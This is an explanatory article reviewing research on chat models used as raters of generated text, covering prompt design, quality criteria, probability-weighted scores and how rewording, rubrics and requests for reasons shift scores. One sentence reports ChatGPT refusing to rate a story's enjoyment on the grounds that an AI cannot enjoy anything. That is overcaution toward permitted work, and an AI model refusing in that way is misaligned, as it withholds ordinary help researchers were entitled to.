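# Chat models as raters of generated text: how the prompt and information about the input change the scores

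## What happens when a chat model is asked to rate a text?

Chat models such as ChatGPT can score text as well as write it. A team that has built a news summariser can give a chat model an article and a summary, ask it to rate the summary's coherence from 1 to 5, and record the number it returns. Researchers usually call this "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). The model that scores is the rater model, and the text it scores is the candidate text. Chat models can also label text that people wrote, for example by sorting complaints by topic, but *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) calls that annotation and reserves the word "evaluation" for scoring another model's output.

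Scoring generated text is hard because most writing tasks have no single right answer. Two good summaries of one article may share few words. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the word sequences a text shares with a reference, which is an acceptable text for the same input, usually written by a person. These measures need a reference for every input, and they give lower scores to good texts that are worded differently. Human raters can handle differences in wording, but they cost money and their work is hard to repeat. Chiang and Lee (2023) pointed out in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?* that the same people are hard to recruit again, and those who do come back have already seen the task.

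Chiang and Lee (2023) gave three certified English teachers and four language models, including ChatGPT, the same instructions and questions for rating 200 stories by people and 200 by GPT-2, a model from 2019. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?*, treated ChatGPT as a human evaluator of summaries, stories and text written from data. (NLG is natural language generation.) Rating prompts, meaning everything the rater model receives, still show signs that they began as instructions for people. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, had GPT-4 fill in a rating form and told it to "keep this document open while reviewing", an instruction that makes sense only for a human rater.

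The use of language models to rate generated text spread quickly. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to read the papers of four conferences from 2020 to 2025 and kept 3,334 on text generation. Fewer than 1 percent of these papers used a rater model before 2023. In 2025, 46 percent did, while 43 percent used human raters. Schmidtová, Mahamood and Dušek (2026), in *Never Truly Out of Fashion*, searched a larger collection for keywords and found far fewer cases, with none before 2023 and then 19, 109 and 224 papers in successive years. They describe their counts as a lower bound, while the method of Yang and colleagues erred towards false positives, so the true level of use is probably between the two estimates. The practice reached medicine later. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) lists 7 studies from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from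 the first two months of 2026.

### The parts of a rating prompt

Suppose a program has turned five facts about a restaurant into a sentence. A complete rating prompt for that sentence could read:

> A computer program wrote a sentence from a list of facts about a restaurant. Rate the sentence for correctness.
>
> Correctness: the sentence states every fact in the list, adds nothing and contradicts nothing.
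>
> 5 = no errors; 4 = one error; 3 = two errors; 2 = three errors; 1 = four or more errors.
>
> Facts: name = Harbour Café; food = Italian; price = cheap; area = riverside; suitable for children = no.
>
> Sentence: The Harbour Café serves cheap Italian food by the river.
>
> Reply with a single whole number from 1 to 5.

The opening lines are the task description. The next part names and defines the criterion, which is the quality the model has to score. The numbers 1 to 5 are the scale, and the description of what each number means is a rubric. The list of facts is the source, the material the program wrote from. The sentence about the café is the candidate text, and the last line is the request for the score. A careful reader would answer 4, because the sentence leaves out that the café is unsuitable for children but gets the rest right.

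Published prompts define their rating scales in different ways. Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT rate texts from 0 to 100 and described only the two ends of the scale. For fluency, 0 meant "disfluency" and 100 meant "perfect fluency", but the prompt did not define the scores in between, such as 60. They also tried a scale of one to five stars. Liu and colleagues asked how engaging a reply in a conversation was, and described all three points of their scale as dull, somewhat interesting and very interesting.

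Some prompts also include a reference for comparison, which Wang and colleagues added in a second set of templates. Others include a format description, which explains how the source is written down. The café list hardly needs one, but a weather table full of abbreviated column names might. A prompt can also assign the model a role. *LLM-based NLG Evaluation*, a survey by Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025), describes work in which models rated news summaries in the roles of politicians and members of the general public.

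### Four criteria, and what a rater needs to see

Quality criteria differ in what the rater has to compare the text with. *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) sorts 111 criteria partly on this basis. Some require only the text, while others also require the input, a set of target texts, or something outside the system.

Naturalness is the degree to which a text reads like something a competent speaker would say. Raters usually judge it from the text alone. In one well-known experiment, they judged whether a native speaker could have produced the sentence, which doesn't require seeing a source. Belz and colleagues prefer to call this quality "native speaker likeness" and reserve "naturalness" for how well a text fits its situation. In their example, a question about an overdrawn bank account is good English but very odd in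 the middle of cooking instructions. To judge naturalness in this stricter sense, the rater has to know where the text will appear.

A text written from a source is correct if it has no omissions, additions or inconsistencies with the source. The café sentence has one omission, which nobody could find by reading the sentence alone. What counts as an error also depends on the task, because a summary is supposed to leave things out. Correctness against the source also differs from truth. If the café raised its prices last month, the sentence still matches the list but is false. For this reason, *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a template for recording how people rated texts, lists factual accuracy among the qualities that need outside knowledge.

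Coherence is the degree to which the contents of a text hang together. According to a widely used definition from a 2005 summarisation contest, a summary should build from sentence to sentence and not be "just a heap of related information". Belz and colleagues say that coherence requires both a sensible order and clear links between the parts, though neither is sufficient. A rater can judge coherence from the text alone, but a single sentence like the one about the café gives little to judge.

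Judging a text's originality requires comparing it with other texts. Edinburgh Napier University's *Output Assessment Criteria* (2019), for example, defines originality in research by whether a work is "distinctive or transformative compared with previous work" in its field. The same applies to a generated poem or story. A rater model given only one poem can compare it only with whatever it retained from training, and the person reading the score has no list of what that was.

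In practice, studies don't always keep to these distinctions. Gao and colleagues note that many supply the source even for fluency, which can be judged from the candidate text alone. Liu and colleagues go further in their coherence prompt. They quote the 2005 definition, which is about the summary's own structure, and then instruct the model to compare the summary with the article and check that it covers the key points. A summary could therefore lose marks for coherence because it omits a key point.

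A criterion's name is therefore a poor guide to what a score measures. Belz and colleagues cite three papers that report "fluency". In one it has no real definition, in another it means grammaticality, and in the third it means grammar together with logic. An earlier survey by two of the same researchers and others found more than 200 names in use for 71 distinct qualities. To settle such cases, Belz and colleagues go by the question the rater had to answer, whatever the paper calls the criterion.

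### From an answer to a number

A chat model writes one token, which is a word or piece of a word, at a time. Before writing each token, it computes a probability for every possible next token based on all the preceding text. The prompt therefore affects how likely the model is to give a score of 3, 4 or 5, and an edit anywhere in the prompt can change those probabilities. If the model writes an explanation before the score, the explanation also affects them, and it can differ from run to run.

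The simplest way to get a score is to take the digit the model writes. Chiang and Lee let their models answer in free sentences and extracted the number with simple rules. ChatGPT occasionally refused to rate how enjoyable a story was, on the grounds that an AI cannot enjoy anything, so they repeated the request until they got a number. Gao and colleagues report that stronger models almost never refuse.

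A model samples the digit it writes from its probabilities, so a second run can give a different rating. Chiang and Lee sampled three answers for each story from the models that allowed it. T0, an early instruction-following model, gave the same digit all three times for only 4 to 10 percent of the stories, depending on the question and on who wrote the stories. Text-davinci-003, a stronger model of the time, did so for 35 to 69 percent. Both models are now outdated, but averaging several samples helps with any model that samples its answers.

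Liu and colleagues went a step further with G-Eval. Their method starts from a task description and a defined criterion. From these the model itself writes a list of evaluation steps, such as reading the article and identifying its main points. The steps go back into the prompt together with the source and the candidate text, and the prompt closes with a form: the name of the criterion, a colon, and a blank. Because the score is the next thing to appear after the colon, all the relevant probabilities sit in one place. (Gao and colleagues cite later work in which asking for an explanation brought scores closer to people's.)

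Liu and colleagues wanted those probabilities because the written digits were crude. On a five-point scale one digit, often 3, tended to dominate, and the models wrote whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, so that many texts ended up tied. They replaced the digit with a weighted sum over the points of the scale:

score = Σ r × P(r)

Here r is a point on the scale and P(r) is the probability that the model writes it. Suppose that for the café sentence, the rater model has a probability of 0.2 for a 3, 0.6 for a 4 and 0.2 for a 5. The score is 0.2 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 4.0. If rewording the definition of correctness changes the probabilities to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the score drops to 0.4 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.7. The most likely digit is still 4, so recording only that digit would miss the change.

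GPT-4's probabilities were not available when Liu and colleagues used it, so they had it answer each prompt 20 times and used the share of each digit as an estimate of its probability. With 20 answers per prompt, each average in the café example would have a standard error of about 0.14, and the difference between the two averages would have one of about 0.20. A real drop of 0.3 on a single text could therefore easily be mistaken for random variation, but an average drop of that size over a few hundred texts would be easy to detect.

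### What a changed prompt can change

The drop from 4.0 to 3.7 is a score shift, which is a change in the score of the same text when the rating prompt changes. Across a set of texts, a new prompt can have three effects that are easy to confuse. It can move all the scores by the same amount, change the order of the texts, or change agreement, which is how closely the model's scores follow human ones.

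Researchers usually report agreement as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line when plotted against each other. Kendall's is the share of text pairs that the two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Spearman's, also common, is Pearson's computed on ranks. The invented scores below show how the three effects differ.

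| | Text A | Text B | Text C | Text D | Mean | Pearson with people | Kendall with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.5 | | |
| Original prompt | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Every score 0.3 lower | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| B and C swap places | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| A, B and C all change places | 3.4 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 0.79 | 0.67 |

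Subtracting 0.3, or any other constant, from every score changes neither correlation. The mean falls by the same amount, so each score stays the same distance from it, and Pearson's formula uses only those distances. Kendall's correlation also stays the same because the higher score in each pair is still higher. In the two bottom rows, the mean is the same as with the original prompt but the order of the texts is different, so a researcher who looked only at averages would wrongly conclude that the wording made no difference. Swapping B and C makes the model's order match the human one. When A, B and C all move, Kendall's correlation stays at 0.67 because the new order corrects one pair but reverses another that was right.

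Scores can also differ in level but agree in direction between models, as they did in Chiang and Lee's results. For how enjoyable the stories were, text-davinci-003 gave the human-written stories an average of 3.99 and GPT-2's stories 3.84, while ChatGPT gave them 2.44 and 1.59. The two models were about a point and a half apart on the human-written stories, but both put the human writers ahead, as the teachers did. Chiang and Lee concluded that absolute scores reflect the evaluator's own leanings, and that comparisons are meaningful as long as the evaluator stays the same. The café example suggests that the prompt should stay the same too.

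A uniform shift still matters when someone makes decisions based on the score itself. Suppose a company publishes only texts that score 3.5 or more. Under the original prompt in the table, B and D pass. If every score is 0.3 lower, only D passes. Both correlations stay the same, but the flip rate, which is the share of verdicts that change, is one in four.

Correlations can also mislead. The form of Kendall's correlation that Liu and colleagues used counts a tied pair neither for nor against the rater, which can inflate the result for a model that gives only whole numbers. On news summaries, GPT-4's whole-number ratings had a Kendall correlation of 0.446 with human ratings, compared with 0.418 for the weighted scores. Spearman's correlation rose slightly with weighting, from 0.502 to 0.514. Liu and colleagues attributed the lower Kendall figure to the ties that weighting had removed.

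The correlation also depends on which texts go into each calculation. Wang and colleagues distinguish between computing a correlation for each source, across the texts that different systems wrote from it, and averaging the results, and computing a single correlation over all the texts. If a new prompt wording lowers the score of every summary of a long article by half a point and leaves the scores for short articles unchanged, the differences between scores within each article stay the same. The averaged correlation therefore doesn't change, but the pooled one can rise or fall.

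## How much does the wording of the instruction change the score?

The rating prompt for the café sentence included the instruction "Rate the sentence for correctness". Rewording this as "How correct is this sentence?" keeps the meaning but can still change the model's score. How large the effect appears depends on what researchers measure. In 2023 they mostly compared averages and correlations and found little effect, but in 2026 several groups counted how many individual verdicts changed and found that many did.

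### Early tests

In *Exploring the Use of Large Language Models for Reference-Free Text Quality Evaluation*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT score 1,000 machine-written storylines for overall quality from 0 to 100. They tried five prompts and compared each set of scores with human ratings.

| Prompt | Spearman with people | Pearson with people |
|---|---|---|
| Default, describing only the scores 0 and 100 | 0.499 | 0.517 |
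| Paraphrase of the default | 0.508 | 0.536 |
| Shortened, naming only what to evaluate | 0.494 | 0.520 |
| Detailed criteria for five bands of scores | 0.461 | 0.484 |
| Reasons first, then the score | 0.472 | 0.508 |

Paraphrasing or shortening the prompt made almost no difference. Detailed criteria lowered the correlations slightly, perhaps because they did not match the standards the human raters used.

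Chiang and Lee tried two additions to the prompt when they had text-davinci-003 rate 400 stories. One was a sentence before the instructions that told the model it was a human worker hired to rate the story. The other, placed after the question, was "Please also explain your decision." The model's average scores for grammar and cohesiveness moved by less than 0.1 on the five-point scale. Its average scores for enjoyment and relevance moved more, by up to 0.23. The human-written stories scored higher than GPT-2's under every prompt, so Chiang and Lee concluded that comparisons are meaningful as long as the instructions stay the same.

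Using the same prompt for both groups matters, even though changing the prompt shifts scores only slightly. GPT-2's stories averaged 3.98 for enjoyment when the prompt asked for an explanation, and the human-written stories averaged 3.99 with the original prompt. Anyone who compared those two scores would have found almost no difference between the groups.

Both studies used models that are now outdated. Each of Chiang and Lee's additions gave the model something new to act on, so they were not paraphrases. The more serious limit is that an average over 200 stories, or a correlation over 1,000 storylines, does not show how many individual scores changed. A side experiment by Chen and colleagues gave an early hint that many might. They asked ChatGPT which of two storylines was worse instead of which was better. When it had called one storyline better, it did not always call the other worse.

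### Counting the scores that change

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) gave 25 models 880 items that people had already labelled, presenting each item under two differently worded instructions. For 250 items, the models decided whether a statement was true. One pair of instructions for this task began "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" For another 250, the models rated the coherence of a news summary from 1 to 5. For the rest, they chose the more relevant of two passages or the better of two responses.

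The researchers used each wording twice to account for answers that vary from run to run. Claude Haiku repeated its coherence score 99.8 percent of the time when the prompt was identical, but only 79.2 percent of the time when the wording changed, so rewording lowered agreement by 20.6 percentage points. Averaged over the models, the drop was 18.1 points for coherence, 5.7 for the truth of statements, 4.5 for the choice between responses and 3.4 for the choice between passages.

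Models from the same company tend to share weaknesses, so 25 models are not 25 independent pieces of evidence. After allowing for this, Bellibatlu and colleagues could establish a drop of more than two points only for coherence and the truth of statements.

Coherence did worst partly because a five-point scale has more boundaries for a score to cross. Merging 4 and 5 into "high" and the lower scores into "low" reduced the loss from 18.1 points to 7.4. Most changes on the full scale were of a single point. Rewording therefore matters less to a team that only wants to separate good summaries from poor ones than to a team that relies on the difference between a 3 and a 4.

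The effect of rewording the instruction varied widely between models. Rewording changed a third of Llama 3 8B's coherence scores, while repeating the same wording changed none. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, rewording changed 16.0 percent of scores and repetition changed 9.8 percent. Newer models were not always steadier. Rewording had almost the same effect on coherence scores for Llama 4 Scout as for the older Llama 3 8B. Within the Qwen 3 family, larger models were not consistently steadier than smaller ones.

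This measure has a trap, because a model that is erratic to begin with can look indifferent to wording. Suppose a model samples its score, and gives the score r with probability p(r) under one wording and q(r) under the other. The expected cost of rewording is then

½ Σ (p(r) − q(r))²

With the café sentence's two sets of probabilities (0.2, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4, 0.5, 0.1), two answers to the same prompt would match 43 percent of the time on average, and two answers to different prompts would match 40 percent of the time. Using different prompts lowers the match rate by only 3 percentage points, although the weighted score fell by 0.3.

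Rewording can seem to have little effect on a model's scores when those scores already vary under an identical prompt. DeepSeek V4 Flash's coherence scores matched 67.0 percent of the time when the prompt was repeated and 61.6 percent of the time when it was reworded. The difference is only 5.4 points, but a third of the scores changed even when the prompt stayed the same. Bellibatlu and colleagues left results out of their averages when repeated answers matched less than 90 percent of the time. They also ran Claude Haiku through an agent program that sent the items in batches of fifty. Haiku became less reliable, repeating only 68.4 percent of its coherence scores, so the apparent effect of rewording shrank from 20.6 points to 12.4 even though Haiku had not become more robust to it.

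The calculation assumes that the two instructions mean the same thing. Bellibatlu and colleagues checked that both wordings in a pair offered the same answers and that neither reversed yes and no, but they had no independent judge confirm that the pairs were equivalent. They made these checks because they had withdrawn an earlier version of the benchmark. Among other faults in that version, one instruction reversed yes and no, which inflated the disagreement for every model.

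### When five wordings score the same answer

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested an original prompt and four paraphrases for each task. Claude 3 Opus wrote the paraphrases and human annotators reviewed them. Five models, including GPT-4o and Kimi-K2.5, scored the same texts with all five prompts. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when all verdicts match and 0 when they match no more often than by chance. Five runs of one unchanged prompt had a kappa of 0.89. Across the five wordings, average kappa was much lower, at 0.40 according to the paper's results table and 0.24 according to its text.

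The size of the drop depended on the criterion, because the wording matters less when a model has something definite to check. Agreement was highest, at 0.69, when models judged whether an answer followed from the evidence supplied. It was 0.47 for correctness and 0.26 for the overall quality of a reply in a conversation.

People appear to be more consistent than the models when the wording varies. Subasic and colleagues had ten annotators rate 650 items under the same varied instructions, and report a kappa of 0.80. They rescaled the human figures to run from 0 to 1, which may make them look higher than an ordinary kappa. They also cite an earlier study in which paraphrased guidelines lowered agreement among human annotators from 0.81 to 0.72. That comparison is cleaner, and the models still do much worse than people.

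Some of the disagreement among models may be reasonable, however. One original prompt asked whether a response was "understandable", and its paraphrase asked whether the response was "clear and easy to comprehend". A clumsy reply can be understandable without being easy to comprehend. Annotators rated how far two prompts required the same evaluation, and their average was 76 out of 100, which is high but leaves room for small differences in meaning. Kappa also penalizes disagreement heavily when nearly every answer is yes, because two raters would then agree most of the time by chance. The figures probably overstate the effect of wording alone, but these two problems are unlikely to explain all of the drop.

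Despite these changes, correlations with human ratings stayed almost the same. Subasic and colleagues compared the original prompt with the best of the five on three datasets with public human ratings. The correlations were 0.42 and 0.44 on one, 0.47 and 0.49 on another, and 0.49 for both prompts on the third. Chen and colleagues had found the same pattern with their paraphrase in 2023.

A small invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose people give two texts a 2 and two other texts a 4. Under one wording the model gives the four texts scores of 2, 3, 3 and 4, and under another it gives them 3, 2, 4 and 3. Both sets average 3 and have a correlation of 0.71 with the human ratings, yet every score has changed. The errors fall on different texts but are equally large, so any summary of the whole set is the same for both wordings. The wording still matters to someone who needs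 the score of one text, such as the second, which gets a 3 under the first wording and a 2 under the other.

In the example, averaging the model's two scores for each text gives 2.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 3.5, which follow the human ratings perfectly. Real errors cancel less completely, but Subasic and colleagues found that averaging over all five wordings gave correlations of 0.54, 0.55 and 0.54 on the three datasets, higher than any single wording. They did not test whether five runs of one prompt would have done as well, so some of the gain may come from repeated scoring rather than varied wording. Testing several wordings in advance and keeping the best one is less promising, since no paraphrase came first on every dataset. The paraphrases closest in meaning, according to an automatic measure of similarity, did not agree more either.

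Rewording the instruction can also change which model ranks first. Subasic and colleagues ranked four models by the scores their outputs received under each of the five wordings. For the correctness of answers to factual questions, 43 percent of the rank positions changed from one wording to another, and GPT-4o finished anywhere from first to third. For replies in everyday conversations, the order was the same under all five. Correctness had the least stable rankings of any criterion, even though its individual scores were among the steadier ones. The models may have scored so close together on the factual questions that a few changed scores were enough to reorder them.

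In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini choose the better of two strong, closely matched responses to the same question. For each of ten questions, Yagubyan ran two prompts 20 times each and took each prompt's majority choice. The two prompts produced different winners on two of the ten questions for GPT-4o-mini and on three for GPT-4.1-mini.

Chance could produce some of these changes, because the models' choices often varied even when the prompt stayed the same. In Yagubyan's main experiment, with 29 questions run 50 times each, an average of 13.6 percent of choices differed from the majority. But the majority of 20 runs matched the majority of all 50 about 97 percent of the time. At that rate, chance alone would change roughly one winner in twenty between two sets of runs, and Yagubyan found five. The sample is small, and the second prompt also added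 step-by-step instructions, so the experiment did not test paraphrase alone.

### Typos, line breaks and synonyms

Even smaller edits can matter. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) made three altered copies of each rating prompt, one with typos in five important words, one with three extra line breaks, and one with synonyms for five verbs or adjectives. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, then used each version to rate summaries, conversations and other responses.

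Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates the ability of a pupil from the difficulty of a question. Choi and colleagues used it to separate the quality of a text from the behaviour of a prompt. In their model, the probability that a text receives a score of k or more is

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − βₖ)))

Here θ is the quality of the text, which is the same for every version of the prompt. The threshold βₖ is the quality at which a text has a 50% chance of scoring at least k, and α is how sharply that chance rises as quality increases. Each version of the prompt has its own α and thresholds. If a typo changes α or the thresholds, it has changed how the rater uses the scale, regardless of the texts' quality.

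Choi and colleagues measured how much θ varied among texts that had received the same score, then calculated how much this spread differed between the original prompt and its altered copies, as a fraction of its average. They treated a model as stable if this fraction was below 0.10. When rating summaries, GPT-4o was stable for relevance (0.05), consistency with the article (0.05) and fluency (0.06), but not for coherence (0.29). GPT-4o-mini was stable for coherence (0.06) but very unstable for consistency (0.92). For the naturalness of replies in conversations, the fraction was 0.28 for GPT-4o and 0.49 for Llama 4 Maverick. None of the seven models was stable on every criterion.

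A value of 0.05 means that texts given the same score vary in quality by about the same amount under each version of the prompt. It does not translate into points on the scale, so the scores themselves could still move up or down. The more useful finding is that the values differ between criteria and between models. A team that finds a prompt robust for one criterion has therefore learned little about its robustness for another criterion or with another model.

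### A bare number or a number with reasons

The last line of a rating prompt specifies the form of the answer, and changing it can matter more than paraphrasing everything before it. In *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, Chiang and Lee (2023) had ChatGPT rate 1,600 summaries of news articles, using the same task description and criteria but four different requests for the score. The first required a score only. The second asked a question, such as how coherent the summary was, and left the form of the answer open. The third asked for a rating followed by an explanation, and the fourth for an analysis followed by a rating. Chiang and Lee averaged the scores from 20 answers to each prompt. The table gives the Pearson correlations with human ratings.

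| Requested answer | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.361 | 0.353 |
| Free answer | 0.460 | 0.476 | 0.477 | 0.324 |
| Rating, then explanation | 0.557 | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.509 |
| Analysis, then rating | 0.635 | 0.537 | 0.479 | 0.444 |

Asking for only a score did worst on every criterion except relevance, where the free answer did slightly worse. Results were similar for the naturalness of replies in conversations, with 0.408 for the score alone, 0.464 for the free answer and 0.524 for a rating followed by an explanation. Chiang and Lee advised researchers always to ask for an explanation or an analysis, but found that neither rating first nor analyzing first was consistently better.

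An analysis written before the score can influence it directly, so its benefit is easy to understand. The results for the other two forms are harder to explain. When ChatGPT was free to answer as it liked, it usually wrote only a number, as it did when required to, yet its scores were closer to the human ones. This may be partly because the wording of the question also differed. For coherence, the free version explained the term by asking how well the sentences "fit together", while the number-only version gave no explanation.

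The result for ratings followed by an explanation is the most puzzling, because the model writes the rating before the explanation. Cutting off each answer after the number would have left the ratings unchanged, so the explanation itself cannot have improved the score.

Chiang and Lee suggest that asking for an explanation changes the ratings because ChatGPT favours ratings that will be easy to justify, and ratings close to the human ones are easier to justify. This is plausible, but they did not test it. A simpler possibility is that the words "scores ONLY" make careless answers more likely, and that almost any other ending to the prompt would work better. Asking for an unrelated sentence after the rating would help distinguish the two explanations.

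Chiang and Lee also tested the evaluation steps from G-Eval, which the model writes for itself before rating. With these steps, the correlation of the bare score rose from 0.344 to 0.450 for coherence but fell from 0.361 to 0.319 for fluency. They point out that the steps often only paraphrase the instructions.

Asking for reasons made ChatGPT's ratings less dependent on other details of the set-up. One test added a persona to the start of the prompt, either a professional and careful human evaluator, paid for the task, or a helpful, polite and honest AI assistant. Neither persona describes what makes a summary coherent. Yet for the bare score with evaluation steps, the correlation for coherence dropped from 0.450 to 0.308 with the human persona and to 0.325 with the AI persona. When ChatGPT analysed the summary first, the correlation dropped only from 0.635 to 0.589 and 0.596. Lowering the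 sampling temperature, which makes a model choose its most likely words more often, had a similar effect. At a temperature of 0.3 instead of 1.0, the correlation for coherence fell to 0.356 for the bare score with steps, but only to 0.589 for the score after an analysis.

This seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, who found that the correlation fell from 0.499 to 0.472 when ChatGPT gave reasons before its score. They noticed that the reasons were similar and mostly negative across storylines. The scores then depended more on the reasons than on the text, so they became lower and harder to tell apart. Giving reasons first will not help a model rank texts if it writes the same criticisms of each one.

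But Chen and colleagues sampled answers to the prompt with reasons five times and averaged them, whereas for the default prompt they took ChatGPT's most likely answer. When they sampled answers to the default prompt as well, its correlation was 0.476, practically the same as with reasons. The two studies therefore disagree less than they seem to. Chiang and Lee found a large gain from reasons, and Chen and colleagues found roughly no effect. The scale may account for some of the remaining difference, because even without reasons, a score from 0 to 100 can separate texts more finely than a score from 1 to 5, which leaves less for reasons to add.

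### Newer models

Later results suggest that asking the model for reasons does not always help. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) used the open model OLMo2-32B-IT to rate hundreds of thousands of short texts from 0 to 2. The model's scores agreed better with human annotations when the prompt asked for the score before the explanation. This order also cut the answer from about 150 tokens to 10.

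Choi and colleagues tested whether reasoning before scoring makes a model's scores less sensitive to typos, line breaks and synonyms. They added a request to reason step by step to a prompt with more detailed instructions. For the naturalness of replies, GPT-4o's instability fell from 0.10 to 0.01 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 0.19 to 0.06. But GPT-4o-mini's rose from 0.21 to 0.47, and its scores on the other four criteria also became less stable. The steadying effect that Chiang and Lee saw in ChatGPT therefore may not occur in other models.

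The form of the visible answer should matter less for reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before they answer. Such a model may write a long analysis even when told to give only a number. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compares models with and without this thinking. On M-RewardBench, a multilingual test of choosing the better response, the thinking model scored 84.45 and the non-thinking one 75.57. Rubrics, examples and references improved the non-thinking models, but they still did worse than the thinking models.

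A model that gives better verdicts does not necessarily give more consistent ones. Subasic and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.1, but they measured how much the two models agreed with each other, not how either responds to a change of wording. *JudgeSense* allows a more direct comparison because it tested both Magistral Small, which Mistral trained to reason, and the ordinary Mistral Small. Rewording the instruction lowered agreement on coherence by 12.4 points for Magistral and 12.6 for Mistral Small. On the truth of statements, it lowered agreement by 14.0 points for Magistral and 11.4 for Mistral Small. In this one pair, training a model to reason did not make its verdicts less sensitive to the wording of the instruction.

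## Does the model follow the definitions and scales it is given?

The rating prompt for the café sentence defined correctness and described every score from 1 to 5. A model could give the sentence a 4 by counting the errors as instructed, or by forming a general impression that the sentence is good but not perfect. A single score doesn't show which it did, so researchers change the definition or the scale and check whether the scores change as they should.

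### What a definition adds

In *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT*, Gao, Ruan and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT rate 1,600 news summaries on four criteria at once, including fluency and coherence. When the prompt only named the criteria, the fluency and coherence scores had a correlation of 0.960, and the model's explanations treated the two together. The researchers then defined fluency as the quality of individual sentences and coherence as how well the sentences fit together. With these definitions in the prompt, the correlation fell to 0.843 and the explanations discussed each criterion separately.

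Some correlation between fluency and coherence scores is natural, because a system that writes clumsy sentences often arranges them badly too. The definitions, which came from the experts' own instructions, made ChatGPT better at telling the two apart, but they did not always bring its scores closer to the experts'. Correlation with expert ratings rose from 0.445 to 0.479 for relevance and from 0.557 to 0.570 for coherence, but fell from 0.410 to 0.341 for fluency.

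Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, varied the amount of guidance more systematically. They used eight collections of texts that people had already rated, covering 34 criteria. One prompt asked only for the quality of the response from 1 (bad) to 5 (very good). A second added the name of a criterion, such as "logicality". A third also defined the criterion and described each score, such as 1 for a story full of absurd things and 5 for one that fully obeys common sense. The table gives the average Pearson correlation with human ratings.

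| Rater model | General quality | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

For GPT-4 Turbo, naming the criterion helped, but the full rubric added almost nothing. The two smallest models gained the most from the rubric, and Phi-3 did worse with it. The rubric raised the average correlation from 0.262 to 0.318 and from 0.273 to 0.340 on two collections of stories, but only from 0.369 to 0.376 on news summaries. The story criteria included unusual ones such as surprise, which models probably interpret less consistently than fluency.

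Murugadoss and colleagues also tested perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model, word by word. They computed it without asking for a score, so no definition could influence it. On criteria about writing quality, perplexity had a correlation of 0.51 with human ratings, compared with 0.44 for scores from prompts. Apparent judgements of style may therefore partly reflect a preference for familiar wording.

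All these models are now outdated. GPT-4 Turbo's result may mean that it ignored the rubric, or that it was already rating by much the same standard. Agreement with people cannot distinguish these explanations when the rubric describes what most readers would call good writing anyway. Distinguishing them requires a rubric that conflicts with the model's own standard.

### Turning the criterion into its opposite

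In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) created such a conflict using HealthBench, a collection of conversations about health with criteria written by clinicians. They had Mistral-7B reverse one criterion for each of 1,000 conversations. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then judged whether the same answer met the original criterion and whether it met the reversed one. The two judgments should be opposite, but they were in only 16.8 percent of pairs when Gemma 7B had written the answers, and in 32.2 percent when Llama 3.1 8B had.

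When the rater gave both versions of a criterion the same verdict, that verdict was nearly always no. It answered no to both for 82.4 percent of Gemma's answers and 64.7 percent of Llama's, and yes to both for only 0.8 and 3.1 percent. Some of these pairs of no verdicts could be right, depending on how Mistral reversed the criterion. Suppose a criterion for the café sentence is "gives the correct price range". If the reversed version is "does not give the correct price range", the verdict must change. But if it is "gives a wrong price range", a sentence that leaves out the price fails both versions. Bagaria and colleagues inspected the pairs by hand, but any reversals of the second kind would still make the rater look less responsive than it was.

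A companion test suggests another reason for caution. The criterion stayed the same, and Mistral wrote one answer to meet it and one to violate it. Across 493 pairs, Qwen got both verdicts right 37.7 percent of the time and both wrong 17.8 percent of the time. It accepted 59 percent of the answers meant to pass and 40 percent of those meant to fail. Some of Mistral's answers may have missed their aim, but a rater that does this badly on the ordinary task would fail the reversal test even if it based every verdict on the criterion it was given. The test shows that Qwen, a small model from 2024, is a poor judge of medical criteria, but it gives little evidence about the large models that most teams would use today.

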